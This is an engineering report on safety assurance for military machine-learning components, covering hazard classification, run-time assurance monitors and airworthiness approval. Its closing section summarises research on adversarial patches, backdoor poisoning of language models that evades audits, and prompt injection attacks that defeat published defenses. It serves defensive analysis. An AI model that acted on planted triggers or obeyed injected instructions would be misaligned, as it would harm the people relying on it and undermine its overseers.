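MIL-STD-882E does not define fault, error, failure or defect, but its definition of software includes computer data. Trained weights (a network's parameters) fit that definition well, because the truck's computer can't detect anyone without them. The definition makes no exception for data that a training program produced, though its drafters may have been thinking of settings and lookup tables in 2012. The training photographs don't fit the definition, because the truck runs without them. A wrong label is therefore a cause of bad software rather than part of the software.

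Counting the weights as software does not make them defective. This matters because the Department of Defense's example criteria in Appendix B are for the risk from "a software implementation or software design defect". The criteria do not use probability. If a defect could contribute to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the risk is High when no independent safeguards remain at the time it occurs, Serious when one remains, Medium when two remain and Low when three remain. The truck's scanner is one safeguard, so missing the soldier would be a Serious risk if the miss counted as a defect.

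### Misses that are ordinary bugs

Some misclassifications have causes that everyone would call faults. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) draws on 1,059 reports, discussions and code changes from the developer websites GitHub and Stack Overflow, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. It sorts 375 faults into 92 types. In an early random sample of 100 GitHub items about fixing problems, 97 concerned generic programming bugs not specific to deep learning. The sample counted fixes in public projects, so it can't show what share of missed pedestrians result from ordinary bugs, but it is a good reason to check the ordinary code first.

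One interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and the program ran without reporting an error. A bug like that on the truck could lower many scores slightly, and the person who is hardest to see would be missed first. The cause may even be outside the learned component. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) describes a problem in a server's output channel that made a learned component fail.

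The truck's team can find many such bugs by running the recorded images through the developers' original network. If that network detects the soldier and the truck's version doesn't, the likely cause is the conversion, the image preparation or the timing.

Other faults are specific to machine learning but still involve an identifiable mistake, such as wrong labels or an unsuitable layer. None of the 375 faults concerned a change to the parameters after training. Investigators who report "bad weights" as the cause have probably stopped looking too early.

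An ordinary problem-report form may not capture causes that lie in data or training. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews but never in the material from the two websites. The truck's form should therefore list data and training as possible causes alongside code.

Sometimes the team will find no mistake in how the component was developed. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that a learned component's output can be wrong even if its developers followed a reliable process. Engineers have three defensible ways to classify such a misclassification.

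### Calling every harmful miss a fault

The truck is meant to stop for people, including a crouching soldier. If the written requirement permits the network to fail to detect the soldier, Avižienis and colleagues would consider the requirement itself faulty. The miss is also as repeatable as many programming bugs, since the network is frozen.

Avižienis and colleagues count even deliberate trade-offs as development faults if they are harmful. A high score threshold that developers chose to avoid false alarms would qualify if it caused harm. People often recognize such faults only after an unacceptable result.

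If every misclassification counted as a software fault, the list of faults would never end, because designers must assume that a learned component will fail periodically, according to Salay and colleagues. A network that misses one person in 100,000 would be faulty in the same sense as one that misses one in ten, so calling a network faulty wouldn't help anyone decide whether it is ready for use.

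### Accepting misses within the specified rate

A contractor might reply that the requirement allowed one miss in 1,000 encounters, so the network met the contract. Engineers already accept this reasoning for radar, whose specifications commonly state a probability of detection. Avižienis and colleagues also partly support it, because they recognize a separate "dependability failure", which occurs when individual failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A system can therefore fail occasionally and still be dependable, although each miss remains a failure.

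One miss in 500 encounters doesn't show whether the network meets its requirement of at most 1 miss in 1,000. A network exactly at that limit would miss at least one person in 39 percent of 500-encounter trials, so the result doesn't prove a breach. It doesn't prove compliance either, because it is also compatible with a true miss rate of almost 1 in 100. To close the report on the grounds that the network meets the requirement, the team would need about 4,740 encounters with no other miss. If the requirement were instead the 5 in 100,000 that the truck needs for probability level D, a network at the limit would miss at least one person in only 2.5 percent of 500-encounter trials, so the single miss would be strong evidence of a breach.

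An average miss rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose only five of the 500 people were crouching, and the network missed one of them. If the miss rate for crouching people were 1 in 1,000, the network would miss at least one of the five only 0.5 percent of the time, so the true rate for them is probably much higher. The team should confirm this with a new trial, because every missed person belongs to some rare group, and a group picked after seeing the result may look weak only by chance.

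Meeting the requirement also doesn't make the risk acceptable. If the miss rate is 1 in 1,000 and the scanner fails in 1 of every 100 missed encounters, the probability of a fatal collision over the truck's life is about 1 in 50. That is probability level B, which makes a fatal hazard a High risk.

### Calling the miss a functional insufficiency

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a car-industry standard for harm that can occur even though nothing has malfunctioned. It attributes such harm to two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, such as a detection range too short for the truck's speed. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives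 misclassification by a car's object detector as an example of what the standard covers.

An insufficiency leads to harm only under a "triggering condition". Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe this as a combination of circumstances, such as bad weather and an object with an unusual appearance. In the soldier's case, it might be the combination of posture, crate and light. Some features of the scene may not contribute, so testers should restage the encounter and change one feature at a time.

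Czarnecki and Kuwajima also argue that ISO 21448 doesn't adequately cover how long a miss lasts. They would define a hazardous pattern, for example by the total time the detector misses an obstacle, and limit how often it may occur. A miss shorter than the truck's 2.75-second margin at full speed belongs in the performance data and doesn't need its own problem report.

For a miss with no identifiable mistake behind it, functional insufficiency is the best of the three descriptions because it gives the team a condition to test without implying that a line of code is wrong. ISO 21448 does not support a contractor who misuses the term to file the miss as a "known limitation" and do nothing more. The standard's introduction calls for the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, explains that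 developers must modify the function and update its requirements if the response to a triggering condition is unacceptable. On a US military program, however, ISO 21448 binds the contractor only if the contract cites it.

### Consequences for the program

| Question | Every harmful miss is a fault | A miss within the specified rate is not a fault | The miss is a functional insufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
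| When can the team close the report? | After it removes the cause or an official accepts the risk | When enough trials support the rate | When the truck responds acceptably to the triggering condition |
| What determines the risk level? | Appendix B's example criteria for defects | The risk matrix and the measured miss rate | The risk matrix, with a separate miss rate for the triggering condition |
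| Is retraining a repair? | Yes | No, it is an optional improvement | It is a modification of the function |
| Who probably pays? | The contractor | The government | The government for a gap in its requirements, the contractor for a missed performance target |

Calling the miss a defect can produce the lower risk level. At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the risk matrix gives High, but Appendix B's criteria give Serious because they count the remaining scanner as a full safeguard, regardless of how often it fails. The team should work out both levels and report the higher one.

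The last row of the table is a rough guide, since the contract's terms decide who pays. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor usually bears the cost of correcting work that doesn't meet the requirements, and the government usually pays for new requirements. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government may pay for much of the work in either case. Each side may therefore have a financial reason to prefer one label. The program office can avoid much of the argument over labels by specifying, before any trial, the permitted miss rate, the groups of people it applies to, and how many rounds of retraining the price includes.

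### Whether retraining fixes the problem

Avižienis and colleagues note that removing one fault can introduce another, so engineers should repeat verification after every correction. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that, for a learned component, this means revalidating the whole system after any retraining, but they do not measure how often retraining causes new errors.

In Shaya's radar experiments, adding training images of most vehicle types at a new angle made the networks less accurate on the types that got no new images. The truck's team could cause a similar problem if it added photographs of soldiers crouching beside crates and the network then began to brake for crates.

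The total number of misses can fall even when retraining causes new ones. Suppose the old network misses 100 of the 10,000 people in a test set and the retrained network misses 80. Retraining might have corrected 20 misses and caused none, or corrected 50 and caused 30 new ones. The team should compare the two networks' results person by person and examine every new miss, especially those involving people the scanner also has trouble detecting.

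Replaying the failed encounter is weak evidence of a repair if the team added those images to the training set. Salay and colleagues observe that training largely makes a network correct on its own training examples. A better test would use about 300 new encounters with crouching people. If the network detects everyone, the test would support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 100.

### A procedure for filing the miss

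Section 4.4.3 of MIL-STD-882E requires the program to record all software contributions to system risk in the hazard tracking system, whether or not anyone calls them defects. If the contract includes Task 304, the contractor must also review deficiency reports for new hazards, but that review could overlook a misclassification that nobody reported as a deficiency. The team should therefore log a misclassification before deciding whether it is a software fault.

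1. Record the miss as a causal factor under the hazard of a moving truck with a person in its path and no braking. Include the images, the code and parameter versions, the distance, how long the miss lasted, and what stopped the truck.
2. Replay the images through the developers' original network. If it detects the soldier, look for a bug in the conversion, the surrounding code or the timing, and file a defect against whichever is responsible.
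3. Check the labels, the training images and the training settings. If someone made an identifiable mistake, file a defect against that item.
4. If there was no such mistake, file a functional insufficiency and name the suspected triggering condition. Stage new encounters to test it and to measure the miss rate.
5. Recalculate the risk. If it is higher than the level an official accepted, get a new acceptance before exposing people to the truck again.
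6. Choose a remedy, such as retraining, another sensor or a lower speed limit. If the team retrains the network, it must repeat the full set of tests and seek approval for the new version.
7. Close the problem report when the tests confirm the remedy or the proper official accepts the remaining risk. Keep the causal factor in the hazard tracking system, so that analysts can find it if the network misses another crouching soldier.

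## Limiting the component through system design and getting it approved for flight

The soldier crouching beside the crate was unharmed because the laser scanner stopped the truck without using the network. Engineers can build the whole design around that kind of protection, an approach called run-time assurance. The learned component runs the vehicle only while a simpler, verified part of the system can still prevent harm, and that part takes over before it is too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real autonomous systems.

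### The four parts

The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system uses the aircraft's predicted path and a map of the terrain, so it could also protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

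| Part | On the F-16 | On the supply truck |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller, which does the normal work | The pilot | The driving software and the network that detects people |
| Monitor, which checks measured quantities | Compares a predicted recovery path with the terrain | Measures the distance to the nearest solid object with the scanner |
| Switching rule, which decides who is in control | Takes over when the recovery path would meet the terrain plus a safety buffer | Takes over when the truck has only just enough room to stop |
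| Verified backup, which reaches a safe state | Rolls level and pulls up at 5 g | Brakes fully through its own circuit |

The backup can be far less capable than the controller it replaces, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. The truck's backup can only stop the truck. It can't follow a route or tell a person from a post, so its code is short enough for engineers to complete every SwCI 1 task on it, including code analysis. That work stays valid when the network is retrained, because the monitor doesn't depend on how the network computes its outputs.

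### A switching rule for the truck

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A truck that is 5 meters from a person and moving at 8 meters per second hasn't hit anyone yet, but it needs 8 meters to stop. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no limit now from the smaller set in which the vehicle can also avoid breaking one later. The switching rule must keep the truck inside the smaller set.

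For the truck, the backup should brake when the distance to the nearest object falls to

d = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a) + e

Here v is the truck's speed, t is the longest delay between a change in the scene and the brakes taking hold, and a is the braking deceleration. A person might be walking toward the truck at speed w, and e is the scanner's measurement error. Suppose the delay is 0.3 seconds, the deceleration is 4 meters per second every second, the person walks at 1.5 meters per second, and the error is 0.5 meters. At 8 meters per second, the distance is

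2.4 + 8 + 3.45 + 0.5 = 14.35 meters

The network should detect people at 30 meters, so the driving software has almost two seconds to brake before the backup does. At a walking pace of 1.5 meters per second, the backup would brake only when the object was about 2.2 meters away.

The same formula gives a speed limit for places where the scanner can't see far. If someone could step out from behind a crate 5 meters ahead, the truck must go no faster than 3.6 meters per second.

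The rule fails if its numbers are wrong. Mud that halves the deceleration raises the distance from 14.35 to 25.35 meters. A truck that kept using the dry-road figure would still be moving at about 4 meters per second when it reached a person standing in its path. The truck also needs about 1.3 meters more than the formula gives if the driving software accelerates from 6 meters per second at 2 meters per second squared during the delay. Engineers should therefore assume the worst command the software could give and the worst surface the program allows the truck to drive on.

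The program also needs a rule for when the backup returns control. The truck needs less room to stop as it slows, so a backup that released the brakes as soon as the formula allowed would return control to software that still detected nobody, and the truck would creep toward the person in a series of jerks. A "latched" design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition holds. For the truck, that condition could be that it has stopped and a sensor shows that the ground in front of the bumper is clear, which would also protect the soldier who bends down there.

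An aircraft's motion is too complicated for a formula like the truck's, so the monitor can predict the backup maneuver while the aircraft flies. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use

h₁(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(s, x)) for s from 0 to T }

where x is the aircraft's present state and φ(s, x) is its predicted state after s seconds of the backup maneuver. The function h is negative when the aircraft is outside a limit, such as a minimum altitude. The function h_b is zero or more when the aircraft has reached a condition that the backup can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. If h₁ is zero or more, the backup can still save the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that errors in such predictions grow with their length, and that a computer checks only sampled points along the path.

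Guardrails, a system by Singletary and colleagues, also avoids an abrupt switch by blending the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft nears a limit, so the pilot notices nothing when the aircraft is far from any limit.

### Grading the risk by the interlocks that remain

An interlock is a safeguard that blocks a mishap when something else has gone wrong. The example criteria in Appendix B, which count how many interlocks remain after a software defect occurs, also cover less severe mishaps:

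| Risk level | For a Catastrophic or Critical mishap | For a Marginal or Negligible mishap |
|---|---|---|
| High | The defect can lead directly to the mishap, or no interlock remains | Not used |
| Serious | One interlock or human action remains | The defect can lead directly to the mishap |
| Medium | Two remain | The defect influences the mishap and leaves a single point of failure |
| Low | Three remain | The defect would be a causal factor, but two remain |

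Under these criteria, the Department of Defense counts only interlocks that are "independent" and "functioning". When the truck is moving at 8 meters per second, only the scanner counts, because the bumper and the remote operator may act too late, so the risk is Serious. At walking pace, all three count because each could prevent serious harm, so the risk is Low.

A program should not report a Low rating for a hazard that could kill someone, because the risk matrix never rates a Catastrophic hazard Low. Safeguards that share a cause of failure, such as a power supply, should count as one. A reviewer can check the count by asking the team to disable each safeguard in turn and show that the others still stop the truck.

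The network's quality still matters after interlocks are added. If the network missed everyone instead of 1 person in 100, the truck would rely on the scanner 2,000 times in its life instead of about 20. With a scanner that fails 1 time in 100, the program could then expect 20 collisions. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present run-time assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller. The scanner also doesn't lower the software criticality index of a function that could kill someone, so the program still needs approved substitutes for the code analysis it can't do on the network.

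### Limits that a monitor can't measure

Run-time assurance works best for quantities that a simple sensor can measure, such as distance, altitude, speed and acceleration. No simple sensor can determine whether a vehicle is civilian. If a missile's network identifies targets, a monitor checking its identifications would have to be another classifier, with the same training and testing problems. A verified monitor could still block an attack outside a permitted area or after a set time, but it couldn't prevent the missile from attacking an ambulance inside the area.

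Such limits are a form of "negative requirement", which states what a system must never do. Fasano and Silva, in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, find that the department's acquisition process has no structured method for developing, managing or testing negative requirements. A useful test of each requirement is whether an engineer can write it in terms of something the vehicle measures. "Never come within 2 meters of a solid object while moving faster than walking pace" passes this test, but "Never endanger a civilian" would first have to be broken down further.

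A measurable boundary may still be wrong for the mission. If the truck has to drive through tall grass but stop for people, it needs its network, because the scanner registers both as obstacles. A backup that stops for every obstacle would also stop the truck in tall grass. If the team sets the scanner to ignore grass, the backup will no longer protect someone lying in it. The program could restrict the truck to cleared roads, or accept that the network is the main protection in grassland and assess that risk separately.

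The monitor also needs its own source of information, because mud on a shared camera lens could defeat both it and the network. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component still sends a regular signal and that incoming data fall within a reasonable range. On an F-16, Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a navigation fault could make it pull an inverted aircraft into the ground. The truck's choice is easier because it can stop whenever its scanner fails, while an aircraft has to keep flying.

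Unnecessary interventions are also a problem. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers decided that Auto GCAS should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery.

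An elevator door can reopen needlessly many times a day without much harm. The harm from a false alarm in the truck is somewhere between that of the elevator and the F-16, since a needless stop delays supplies and may cause the vehicle behind to hit the truck. If dust triggered one false stop every 2 kilometers, the truck would stop 20 times on a 40-kilometer route, and its users would soon look for a way to disconnect the scanner.

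Many switching rules intervene too early. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) notes that existing design methods are known to be overly conservative and can in principle still allow a safety violation. In simulated flights, the paper's method left the experimental controller in charge for longer while keeping a safety guarantee. Any such guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, so it doesn't cover the truck if the real brakes are weaker than the modeled ones.

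### Airworthiness approval and the 2022 advisory

The US Air Force has written advice on approving learned components in aircraft. It concerns airworthiness, which the Department of the Air Force (2025) defines as the ability of a particular aircraft configuration to take off, fly and land safely within approved limits.

The criteria come from MIL-HDBK-516C, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). It covers structures, propulsion, crew systems and other areas, including system safety (section 14) and computer systems and software (section 15). A program office uses the handbook to write a "certification basis", which lists the criteria that apply to its aircraft, the standard for meeting each one, and the method of showing compliance. The program then prepares a compliance report. The U.S. Air Force's airworthiness bulletin on the process requires this report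 to include the hazards and risks of any criteria the design does not meet, so an unmet criterion doesn't necessarily end the program.

Learned components will usually fail to meet some criteria. The U.S. Air Force's advisory AA-22-02, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), groups neural networks and similar software as "complex functions". The advisory applies to every aircraft that the Air Force, its reserve or the Air National Guard owns, leases, operates or modifies. Section 15 developed around software with a finite set of programmed states, defined data flows and expected outcomes. Complex functions that support safety-critical functions typically do not meet all of Section 15's verification expectations, and the Air Force cautions that ordinary software testing and analysis may not be enough for them.

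The advisory therefore tells program offices that they may need special architectures and a tailored set of standards and methods of compliance, and that they should coordinate with the Air Force's airworthiness specialists early in development. This is sound advice, because a separate sensor, computer and control path are much cheaper to include at the start than to add to a finished aircraft.

The advisory is two pages long and doesn't name an architecture or supply the tailored criteria. Run-time assurance is an obvious candidate for the architecture. For a learned autopilot, a program could propose to apply section 15 in full to the monitor and backup. For the autopilot itself, it could propose to replace the criteria that depend on readable code with data checks, flight tests and limits that the monitor enforces. The specialists would have to agree to this. A reviewer should also ask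 how the autopilot behaves within those limits, because a monitor that keeps an aircraft above 1,000 feet is not evidence that the autopilot can land.

No later advisory appears to have replaced this one. Dayton Aerospace, a consultancy, lists the public documents in its *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*. Nine of them are newer than this advisory, the latest from June 2025, and none mentions AI in its title. One is Change Notice 9 to MIL-HDBK-516C, from November 2024. A program office should use the amended text of section 15 when it drafts its certification basis.

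### What learned controllers have done in flight

Most of the public flight evidence comes from the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control systems. In late 2022, the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) let AI software fly it under conditions that The Air Current describes as tightly constrained. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft could fight another aircraft in the air, but that its tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, or other kinds of mission.

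Later tests have gone further. In 2025, students at the school flew Have Remy with Lockheed Martin to develop a method for training and evaluating tactical AI. Aerospace America reports a flight in which AI banked and dived an F-16 to practice evading missiles while neither of the two people aboard was in control. The HAVE HEAT tests of 2026 removed one of the earlier restrictions, the lack of real sensors. AI software on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights.

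These flights show that the Air Force can approve learned controllers for limited tests with people aboard. There were far too few flights to give a useful failure rate. Even if all 27 intercepts were independent and free of safety problems, the true rate of problems could plausibly be as high as 1 in 10 intercepts.

Singletary and colleagues tested run-time assurance on the same aircraft. In five flights, they flew 14 test scenarios with limits on acceleration, altitude and position, alone and in combination. The pilot tried to break the limits, and Guardrails enforced them every time. Fourteen successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent. The stronger evidence is that the flights agreed with a mathematical argument for why the limits should hold, even under commands chosen to break them.

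However, Guardrails supervised a human pilot in those flights, not a learned controller. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related system overrode a neural network that was flying toward another aircraft, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The monitor works the same way for any controller, so the tests with a human pilot are relevant to learned controllers. They don't show how often a network would push the aircraft to its limits, or whether it would behave sensibly when it regained control.

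The gap matters for the more than one thousand uncrewed combat aircraft that the Air Force plans to buy to fly with crewed fighters. In X-62A tests, people in the cockpit can serve as the last interlock. An uncrewed aircraft has only a remote operator, who sees less and responds after a radio delay. A safety case based on the X-62A would therefore have to replace the pilot with another safeguard or show that the operator is as effective.

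### Rating the pilot's interventions

Test pilots have long rated how an aircraft handles and how hard they have to work, but no standard scale covers how often they have to rescue it from its own software. Joslin, a former military test pilot, proposed one in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). After each intervention, the pilot answers a few yes-or-no questions and arrives at a rating:

| Condition | Pilot used an existing procedure | Pilot had to improvise | What the pilot avoided |
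|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 2 | Inconvenience |
| Abnormal | 3 | 4 | Minor damage or injury |
| Emergency | 5 | 6 | Major damage, serious injury or death |

The ratings could help a safety engineer estimate what would happen without a pilot. Suppose a learned autopilot flies for 200 hours and the pilot intervenes eleven times, with ten interventions rated 1 and one rated 5. If the aircraft would have crashed without the intervention rated 5, the estimated crash rate for an uncrewed version is one per 200 hours. Measured per flight hour, that is probability level C and a High risk. The ten minor interventions show where the software needs work but shouldn't count toward the crash rate.

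The scale records only the problems that the pilot notices, so an inattentive pilot makes the software look safer. Some interventions are also unnecessary or make things worse, and Joslin advises evaluators to check whether each one was appropriate. *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a conference talk by Joslin, tried the scale on voluntary safety reports to NASA because flight-test reports were often proprietary. The NASA reports are unverified and come from ordinary flying with conventional automation. A program that adopts the scale should have several evaluators rate the same recorded interventions and check how closely they agree.

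### What civil aviation allows

Civil aviation requires much lower failure rates. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure in a commercial aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. That is a thousand times lower than the upper limit of probability level E, if the military program also measures risk per flight hour. Since testing can't demonstrate such a low rate, civil developers depend even more on architecture and on the quality of the development process.

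Developers of ordinary airborne software follow DO-178C, which resembles MIL-STD-882's levels of rigor. It requires more work when a software failure would be more serious, including tracing requirements to code and, at the top level, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A neural network causes the same difficulties under DO-178C as it does at SwCI 1, MIL-STD-882's highest software criticality level. Delseny and colleagues identified seven main challenges to certifying a network, including specifying what it should do, showing that its data are representative, and verifying the result.

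*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from an SAE International industry committee, reviews whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and sets out what a new one would need. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing that standard jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. A contract shouldn't cite either number until the program office has confirmed that SAE or EUROCAE has issued the document and that the relevant regulator accepts it, because an industry standard does not by itself authorize flight.

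Regulators have so far been most open to components that stop learning before they enter service. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety, as Defense Acquisition Magazine describes it, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The truck's frozen network would count as learned AI. Hobbs and colleagues see run-time assurance as a near-term path to certification for such components, because developers can apply existing software standards to the monitor and the backup without waiting for a new standard for the network.

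## Handling deliberate manipulation by an adversary

The laser scanner can stop the truck when the network misses a person, whether the cause is fog or an enemy interfering with the network. But MIL-STD-882E treats these causes differently, and a program can pass both its safety and security reviews without anyone analyzing the interference.

### The gap between two offices

The standard defines a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury or other loss, but it doesn't specify whose intention counts. An enemy who causes the truck to hit a soldier intends the death, so a literal reader would leave the collision out of the hazard log. The truck's operators, however, didn't intend to hit anyone, and the collision would plainly be a mishap if the pattern on a soldier's poncho happened to have the same effect on the network. Under Section 4.2, safety staff are also not responsible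 for managing hazards that belong to other disciplines.

Security has a separate approval process. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts it to AI. An authorizing official decides whether a system may operate. If the program can't fix a serious weakness before deployment, the official can refuse approval or justify going ahead in a Plan of Action and Milestones, the security staff's own list of open problems. The guide warns of poisoned data sets and calls for tests in realistic contested conditions, but it sets no performance expectations. An official could therefore approve the truck without knowing how often an enemy could make it fail to detect someone. In September 2025 the Department of War announced a replacement for the underlying process, so a program should ask its authorizing official which rules apply.

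*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a weakness can escape both the security and safety reviews. Penetration testers may check only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but overlooks what a manipulated sensor input could make the robot do. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, treat adversaries as an external cause of risk that belongs in the ordinary risk assessment. They also drop the word "unintentional" from the standard's definition of a mishap. They explain this change only as a way to shorten the standard's list of harms, so the omission may be an accident.

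In the Navy's study of delivery robots, the team classified attempted package theft as a safety concern so that it could investigate the robots' neural network. Nagy and Sivapragasam acknowledge that theft would normally be a security issue. Nothing in MIL-STD-882 would prevent another program from assigning the same theft to its security office.

### Whether manipulation belongs in the hazard log

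The case for including manipulation in the safety analysis is that the harm and the safeguard are the same whatever the cause. A scanner that stops a truck for a person in fog also stops it for a person whom an enemy has hidden from the truck's neural network. Much of the standard also applies when the cause is unknown. The severity category, the software criticality index and Appendix B's count of remaining interlocks don't use probability.

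The case for leaving manipulation to security is that the risk matrix needs a probability, and an intelligent opponent has no failure frequency. An enemy keeps using whichever attacks work, so fixing one weakness changes which attack comes next. The standard allows verbal descriptions when frequency data are missing, but "unlikely, but possible" would be a guess about the enemy's plans, and people running a program under pressure could choose whatever level they wanted.

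That objection is sound, but it applies only to the likelihood of an attack, so the consequence still needs analysis. A workable compromise is to make the safety office responsible for analyzing what happens to people when the network is wrong and which safeguards remain. The security office then assesses who could interfere, with what access, and how often the program should plan for it. Both offices write in one hazard record, and the security office's list of open problems refers to it.

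The record should give the risk per attack and state the number of attacks as an assumption. If an enemy can make the network miss a person every time, each attacked encounter adds about 0.01 to the probability of a fatal collision, because the scanner fails to stop the truck in 1 of every 100 encounters that the network misses. At the permitted miss rate of 5 in 100,000, the 2,000 ordinary encounters in the truck's life add only 0.001 in total, a tenth of the risk from a single attack.

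A shared record also exposes conflicts between the offices. Section 4.2 warns that a measure optimized for one discipline may create hazards in another. For example, the truck stops whenever its scanner fails, which protects bystanders but lets an enemy who can disable the scanner choose where the truck stops. Security staff might want the truck to keep driving in that case, but it would then have no backup.

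### Altered inputs

An enemy can make a component give the wrong answer by changing what it senses. Researchers test this digitally, by editing an image file in which they control every pixel, or physically, by changing an object in front of the camera. The results are not interchangeable, because distance, angle, light and movement all interfere with a physical attack.

In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a printed shirt hid its wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in 74 percent of digital tests and 57 percent of physical ones. An earlier method succeeded only 18 percent of the time. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), stickers on a stop sign caused a neural network to misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car.

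Both studies tested attacks designed with access to the target network. An enemy may lack that access but could capture a supply truck, so the program should assume that the parameter file will eventually become known. The percentages are also per image, whereas the truck has about 27 images in which to detect a person in time. These tests don't show how often an attack would work in all of them.

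Attacks on military AI could work better or worse on a battlefield than in tests. Mud and bad light might stop an attack that worked in a car park, while an enemy with months to prepare might improve on it. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes the agency's program for attacking military AI in realistic tests, notes that earlier tests were far more controlled than a battlefield and calls the operational risks "largely unknown".

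### Poisoned training data

Someone who can add to the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Accidental data defects tend to cause errors that an ordinary test can find, but the same test would miss a backdoor unless its inputs included the trigger.

An attacker may need very few poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 documents were not enough. The attack worked on the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text.

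Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the models tested were not image networks, so 250 cannot be taken as a threshold for the truck. The result still shows why the percentage of training data that is poisoned is a poor measure of safety. If 250 of a million training images were poisoned, a random audit of 1,000 would have only a 22 percent chance of including at least one, and the auditor would still have to recognize it.

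Adding clean data can even make data poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples never showed the hidden behavior, which was to answer in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German in 72 percent of its responses to prompts with the trigger, and never without the trigger. A small network that reads handwritten digits showed a similar effect. It misread 9.8 percent of new digits that carried the trigger after training on 500 poisoned images, and 60.5 percent when the researchers added 9,000 clean images.

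Clarke and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples alone do little to teach a model to connect the behavior with the trigger, because the trigger and the task always occur together in them. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, would teach the model that the behavior depends on the trigger. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data did not produce it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on only clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor. The order of training therefore seems to matter, though the two teams used different models and attacks.

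This means the truck's team can't rely on training a trial network on a supplier's images alone and checking whether it misbehaves. The images could pass that check and still produce a backdoor once the team merges them with its own, so any test for poisoning should use the network trained on the final mixture. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends measures such as encryption to protect training data. Encryption can protect images in storage, but it doesn't help if someone altered an image before the program received it.

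### Planted instructions to language models

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. The truck's person detector doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't read text. The risk would arise if the program added a language model to plan routes from depot messages, because a forged message could contain an instruction to change the route.

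In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues tested models on simulated office tasks with instructions planted in the material. The attacks succeeded against the best-performing models in under 25 percent of cases, and in 8 percent after the researchers added a detector. These results are for 2024 models and a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had found success rates near zero.

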